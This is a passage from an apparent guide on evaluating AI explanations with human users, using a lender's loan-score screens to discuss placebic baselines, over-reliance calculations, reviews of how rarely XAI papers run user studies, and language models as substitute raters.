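The lender now has an attribution that passed its checks and two screens that present it. It doesn't yet know whether officers who see the explanation make better decisions than officers who see only the score. To find out, the lender needs human-centred measures, because model-centred measures only compare the explanation with the model.

The earlier checks still come first. *Explainability in Focus*, a report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly on a 2025 research seminar, recommends confirming that an explanation is technically sound before studying it with users. Suppose the officers ignore the chart. If the lender knows that the attribution is right, it can look for the cause in the content, the screen or the officers' habits. Otherwise, the attribution may be wrong, and the officers may have been sensible to ignore the chart.

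### Stating the task

Researchers have often tested explanations without deciding what the explanations were for. Jessica Hullman blames some of the field's disappointments on this in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper she wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. She suggests describing each use of an explanation as a decision problem, by listing the possible actions, the information a person has when choosing, the unknown fact that determines which action is best, and a rule for scoring the result.

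A loan officer sees the application and the screen, and must approve or refuse the loan without knowing whether the applicant would repay. The lender might score these decisions by profit or by how many are correct. An applicant who receives a refusal letter has a different decision to make, such as whether to dispute a missed payment, so the letter needs its own test.

Hullman recommends two calculations before recruiting participants. The first estimates how much a perfect decision-maker would gain from seeing individual files instead of treating every applicant alike. If 97% of the applicants who score near 52 repay, and nothing in the files identifies the other 3%, approving them all is about as good as any other policy, so no explanation could improve the decisions much. The second estimates how much the files would add for a perfect decision-maker who already knew what the officers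 had decided. If the files would add little, the officers already use most of what they contain.

A perfect decision-maker would gain nothing from the attribution, because the explanation method computes it from the file and the model's output. Real officers may still benefit if it draws their attention to something they overlooked in the file. Hullman notes that many experiments find little benefit from explanations, and that without these calculations nobody can tell whether the explanation was poor or the task left no room for improvement.

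Her approach suits officers better than applicants, because the law may entitle an applicant to reasons even if they don't affect what the applicant does next.

### Participants and comparison groups

Participants should be the people who will use the explanation. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that many papers recruited college students to judge explanations meant for people such as pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. Other papers recruited only two or three experts. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) excluded 18 of 274 papers from *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* because the participants knew nothing relevant to the task, such as people without medical training who assessed predictions of breast cancer.

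For the officers' screen, the lender should randomly assign loan officers to one of four versions:

- the application alone
- the application and the score
- the application, the score and an empty explanation
- the application, the score and the real explanation

An empty, or "placebic", explanation looks like an explanation but tells people nothing new. For the loan, it might be "The score is 30 because the model has assessed this applicant's details." It should be about as long as the real explanation and appear in about the same place on the screen. If officers do equally well with both, the benefit comes from having something to read rather than from the reasons.

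*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used this design to teach chess tactics. One group of players received only recommended moves from an assistant. A second group also got a sentence such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they could already infer from the recommendation. A third group got a usable reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The players then solved new puzzles without help and rated the assistant. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality, which makes "no explanation" too weak a baseline for testing a new method.

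Doctors can also be impressed by a meaningless explanation. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians in Vienna to estimate from medical records how likely each of 59 critically ill patients was to survive. The physicians then saw an estimate from an AI system and could revise their own. They believed there were two systems, but both gave the same predefined estimates. One also displayed a graphic of influential factors, with values the researchers had generated at random.

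Laxar and colleagues measured how far the physicians moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − advice).

A physician who starts at 60%, receives advice of 30% and settles on 50% has moved 10 of the 30 points toward the advice, a weight of 0.33. This was also the median weight in the study. The median was 0.35 without the graphic and 0.31 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Months later, the researchers asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median of 4 out of 10 to the system without the graphic and 7 to the one with random factors.

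If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have counted the random graphic as a success. No group received a real explanation, so the study doesn't show whether accurate reasons would have changed the physicians' estimates.

### What to measure

Since ratings and behaviour can differ this much, the lender should collect both.

| Measure | How to collect it for the loan | What it leaves open |
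|---|---|---|
| Observed understanding | Hide the score and ask officers to predict it, or ask how the result would change with no missed payments | Whether they use this knowledge when they decide |
| Decisions | Count the final decisions that were correct | Whether officers followed the system or judged for themselves |
| Reliance | Count accepted recommendations separately for cases where the system was right and wrong | Why they accepted them |
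| Satisfaction, trust and perceived understanding | Ask for ratings | Whether the ratings are justified |
| Time | Record how long each file takes | Whether extra time went into thinking or into deciphering the chart |

Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding, because the gap between them shows who is overconfident. They also suggest asking people how confident they are in each answer and analysing each question separately, since an officer may understand the reasons for a score but misread the what-if results.

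Testing explanations on simplified tasks is cheaper than testing them on real decisions, but it can lead to a different conclusion. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. They found that how well explanations did when people predicted an AI's output didn't indicate how well they would do when people made decisions with the AI's help. Ratings of trust and preference didn't indicate this either.

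Prediction tasks are still useful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* defends them as a minimum requirement, arguing that an explanation that doesn't help people predict a system under controlled conditions is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. The lender could therefore reasonably use a prediction task to reject a bad chart in an afternoon, before taking officers away from their work for a longer experiment.

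### Reliance in a hundred cases

Counting correct decisions isn't enough either. Suppose officers review 100 old applications, each with a correct answer of yes or no, and the system recommends the right answer on 80. An officer who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the case right, because there are only two possible answers.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
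| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 | 8 |
| Correct final decisions | 70 + 12 = 82 | 76 + 8 = 84 |
| Over-reliance | 8/20 = 40% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Under-reliance (right recommendations rejected) | 10/80 = 12.5% | 4/80 = 5% |

The explanations didn't help the officers tell good advice from bad. The officers accepted more of both, 88 recommendations instead of 78, and made more correct decisions because the system is right four times as often as it is wrong. Reporting only the number of correct decisions would make it seem that the explanations had improved the officers' judgment.

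The benefit therefore depends on the system's accuracy. If a is the share of recommendations that are right, and the officers keep accepting right and wrong advice at the same rates, the explanations change the share of correct decisions by

0.075 × a − 0.20 × (1 − a).

At 80% accuracy, this is a gain of 2 percentage points. The gain falls to zero when accuracy drops to about 73%. Officers are supposed to be a safeguard when the system does badly, but if a recession made it right only 60% of the time, the explanations would lead them to make 3.5 fewer correct decisions in every hundred.

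The kind of error matters too. In the table, the explanations prevent six errors in which officers would have overruled good advice, but add four in which officers follow bad advice. If each added error harms the lender or the applicant more than one and a half times as much as each prevented error would have, the explanations do more harm than good.

A gain of two points is also hard to detect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* calculates that about 50 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points. With the same spread of results, detecting two points would take more than 900 people per group, and few lenders have that many officers. The rise in over-reliance from 40% to 60% is larger, but it can be measured only on the 20 wrong recommendations the officers see. Adding more wrong recommendations would make the measurement more precise, but officers who notice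 that the system is often wrong will start to distrust it, and the test will no longer resemble their work.

The lender can learn more from a small group if each officer works both with and without explanations, on different files and in random order. The lender knows the correct answer only for loans it granted, so the test files will contain fewer doubtful applicants than the officers normally see.

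### How often researchers test with people

Three reviews have counted how often papers on explainable AI include tests with people, and their results differ by a factor of almost thirty.

| Review | Papers counted | How the reviewers found human tests | Share with human tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract | Keywords in titles and abstracts, then manual review of 253 papers | 0.7% |
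| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences, 2014–2020 | Manual classification | About 20% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 at three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2024 | A language model answered questions about each paper | 11% |

The lowest figure is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for a word such as "user" or "human" just before one such as "experiment", "test" or "evaluation", and found 128 papers that had tested explanations with people. Their published search terms don't include "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only "a user study". Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers with user studies, and the healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues alone included 82.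 If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had undercounted tenfold, the share would be only 7%.

The other two reviews cover narrower groups of papers. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced a method, where researchers have the most reason to show that it works. They found that one in three offered only a few examples that looked convincing. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. When they checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. That error rate leaves some doubt about a figure as low as 11%, but the gap between that figure and the 56% of the same papers that claimed to test faithfulness is clearer.

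None of these percentages describes the whole field. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that tests with people are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which they didn't include. Still, a lender that picks a new method from a machine-learning conference should assume that nobody has tested it with the people it is meant for.

Many of the existing tests are weak. According to Pičulin and colleagues, most of the 607 papers lacked a comparison with a baseline or an empty explanation, didn't discuss their limitations, couldn't be reproduced, and didn't closely reflect real users and settings. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers they reviewed didn't report how many people took part. Some papers asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared the method with an alternative that contained grammatical errors or obvious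 flaws in logic.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. Only four had run a user study. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Ease of use or good documentation influenced 18 respondents' choice of method, while rigorous research influenced only 10. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 had trouble explaining the results to end users.

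Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations helped them at least moderately. They may well be right, since many used explanations to debug models or understand data, and a developer who finds a bug can verify it directly. But people who don't know how to check an explanation will also have trouble noticing when one has misled them.

### Effects on decisions

Researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern as in the hundred-case example. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites other experiments with similar results, but also some in which explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions.

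*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* offers some evidence that explanations may make people less likely to follow wrong advice. Its 23 participants decided whether to admit invented cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. They judged five patients with only a score and a recommendation from a real tool, then five others with an added explanation. In each set, the tool wrongly advised sending one patient home, because it considered only the severity of the COVID-19 and ignored emergencies caused by cancer or its treatment. Fifteen participants (65%) followed the wrong advice without an explanation, and eleven (48%) followed it with one.

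The difference is only four people. The two patients had different conditions, and everyone saw them in the same order, so practice or an easier case could account for the difference. Even with the explanation, almost half of the professionals would have sent home someone who needed to be in hospital.

The same explanation may have sped participants up when they agreed with the tool and slowed them down when they disagreed. When they agreed, they took a median of 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 without. When they disagreed, they took 84 seconds with it and 61 without, although this second difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suspect that explanations reassure people who already agree and make those who disagree think longer. If they are right, explanations help least when the officer and the model make the same mistake.

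Experiments on other layers had similar results. People who could see an interpretable model's calculation were worse at catching its large errors. Narratives written by language models made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make their decisions more accurate. People also followed wrong loan advice too often, whether they used a dashboard or a chat. Designs that made people think before they saw the advice reduced over-reliance more reliably than adding an explanation did.

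Reviews that combine many studies don't yet resolve the matter, partly because the studies measure different things. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, notes that some explanations raise trust in particular settings but not in others. A lender couldn't conclude much from a rise in trust anyway, because in the hundred cases, officers who trusted the system more would have accepted more of its mistakes.

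An explanation may help only if it lets people check the recommendation against something they know. A doctor who notices that the tool's list of factors doesn't include last week's chemotherapy has a reason to overrule the tool, but a bar showing a large contribution from a blood value gives no such reason. The loan officer's note is meant to provide one by stating that the model has no data on savings or on why the applicant missed the payments. The lender could test the effect of that sentence by showing half the officers the chart without it.

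### Whether better scores mean better results for people

Tests with people would be less necessary if model-centred scores predicted how much an explanation helps. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports the most controlled test of this so far. The researchers generated random curves and added one decisive feature to each, a peak for class A or a valley for class B. Shading marked the part of the curve that an AI had supposedly used to classify it. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the true explanation and could make the shading wrong by a set amount. The shading covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the decisive region, and any remainder fell on an irrelevant stretch next to it.

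Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the true pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
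| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Large errors in the explanations clearly hurt people's performance. When explanations were 70% or 55% correct, people did little better than guessing, and nobody got more than 75% of their answers right. The difference between 100% and 85% correct explanations was inconclusive, with a plausible range from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. A developer who improves a faithfulness score from 0.85 to 0.90 therefore can't assume that anyone will notice.

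Even with perfect explanations, many participants performed near chance, while the others formed a separate cluster with high accuracy. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, so people who receive flawed explanations can't be relied on to report that they are confused.

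Earlier comparisons of real explanation methods found weaker links between an explanation's correctness and people's performance. According to the same paper, Colin and colleagues had people learn from saliency maps and then predict an image classifier's output. They found no clear relationship between the maps' correctness scores and people's accuracy, and on some datasets people predicted worse with more correct maps. The methods also differed in how complex their maps looked, which could have hidden a benefit from correctness. The experiment with shaded curves avoided this problem by keeping the appearance the same, but its curves had no meaning, so it can't show how much a loan officer's own knowledge would make up for a flawed chart.

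Scores for counterfactual explanations also match people's judgments poorly. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) computed seven common measures for 85 counterfactuals, including how many features changed and how far the new case was from the original. They then had 167 people rate the counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Across all the data, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the combined rating, and it was modest (0.31). The trust score compares how close a counterfactual lies to known cases of its new class and of other classes.

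The links also changed from one dataset to the next. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in explanations about poisonous mushrooms, but more comprehensive ones in explanations about obesity. They found no significant link for heart disease. Combining measures didn't help much. In their detailed example, the best combination of three measures explained a third of the variation in satisfaction, and adding more made the predictions worse. With at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong links. It also measured satisfaction, and a counterfactual can help someone who finds it unsatisfying.

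The most favourable evidence comes from Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*. Their score is high when a model performs well without the features an explanation ranks lowest, but badly without those it ranks highest. They report that explanations with higher scores agreed more closely with people's ratings of words as positive or negative in feeling, and with the areas people had marked in photographs.

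This agreement shows that the highlighted evidence was plausible, but not that it helped anyone. It also depends on the model using the same evidence as people, which the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow did not do.

Together, the results support using model-centred scores to reject bad explanations, but not to choose between good ones. If the lender's attribution fails the removal test badly, officers are unlikely to learn anything true from it. But when two attributions pass, a slightly higher score for one is no reason to expect officers to make better decisions with it.

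### Language models as stand-ins

Testing explanations with people is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun using language models as judges instead. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. GPT-5.4 took the role of a machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user, and scored eight qualities from 1 to 7. The researchers also asked 48 people to rate explanations of two models' predictions about whether one telephone customer would leave, to see whether GPT-5.4's scores resembled human ones.

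The overall correlation was 0.69, but it comes from only 32 pairs of average ratings, for four explanations on eight qualities. Part of it may reflect agreement that explanations in general are clearer than they are useful, rather than agreement about which explanation is better. For individual qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, meaning how well an explanation supports the next step. Neither extreme is reliable, because with only four explanations to rank, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24.

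A negative result for actionability would be particularly bad for the lender, which wants its letter to lead applicants to a useful next step. The study also doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can imitate an end user, because the comparison was averaged across all four roles. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings barely correlated with the results of a removal test on the same explanations (−0.13), although they did correlate with how stable the explanations were. A language model, like a person, can't tell from reading an attribution whether it accurately describes the model being explained.

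Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues propose using the ratings to screen many explanations and decide which ones people should test, not to replace human studies. That seems reasonable for wording. A lender could have a language model read fifty versions of its letter and flag the ones that seem to promise approval. The approach seems less suitable for testing reliance, since a simulated officer has no queue of 60 files and no habit of clicking past a chart. The simulated readers in the electricity experiments became worse at spotting unreliable forecasts when they received narratives, but nobody has checked whether people given the same texts make the same mistakes.

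### What each kind of test can settle

Some researchers prefer to evaluate explanation methods without human participants, and Nauta and colleagues collect their arguments. People tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so participants in a user study may give low ratings to a method that accurately reveals a model's strange behaviour. User studies are also hard to replicate and compare, and those that use online crowd platforms often pay participants poorly. Computed measures avoid these problems, and a developer can repeat them every time the model changes.

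Sokol and Vogt go further and argue that user studies can't validate the explanation method at all. The results from the physicians in Vienna support this. The physicians recalled high trust in random factors, and they had no way to find out that the factors were random. Adding more physicians to the study wouldn't have helped. Whether missed payments really took 20 points off the score depends on the trees, so the lender has to run them to find out.

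The opposite argument is just as sound for the other layers, since a faithful attribution that officers misread hasn't explained anything to them. Suh and colleagues compare an untested explanation to a signal sent without confirming that anyone received it. They argue that properties such as brevity or natural language don't make testing unnecessary, because people can misunderstand short texts in their own language. They also want interpretable models tested with people, including models that experts helped design, and cite research in which experts vastly overestimated their understanding of methods they had helped create.

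The lender needs both kinds of test and should decide in advance what it will do with each result. If the attribution fails its checks, the lender should not show it to officers, even if they like it and make better decisions with it. The improvement might come from a few files in which the wrong reasons happened to support the right decision. If the attribution passes but officers decide no better than with the empty explanation, the lender can change the content or the screen and test again, or show officers only the score. It should also set a limit on over-reliance, such as no more than occurs with the score alone, because accuracy can rise slightly even while officers become less vigilant.

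The letter has other aims besides improving decisions. The lender could ask recently refused applicants why it refused them, whether any entry in their record is wrong, and what they plan to do now. An applicant who answers "I'll pay off 12,000 and reapply" has misunderstood the letter, because that change alone would bring the score to only 50. The lender can count such answers without asking applicants whether they were satisfied.

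Testing continues after the system goes into use, because officers' habits change. The lender can keep hiding the score on a random sample of files until the officer has made a first decision, and track how often officers then switch to the system's answer. For approved loans, it will eventually learn which of those switches were mistakes. It usually won't learn this for refused applicants, so it can't detect over-reliance on wrong refusals unless a second officer reviews some of those files without the score.
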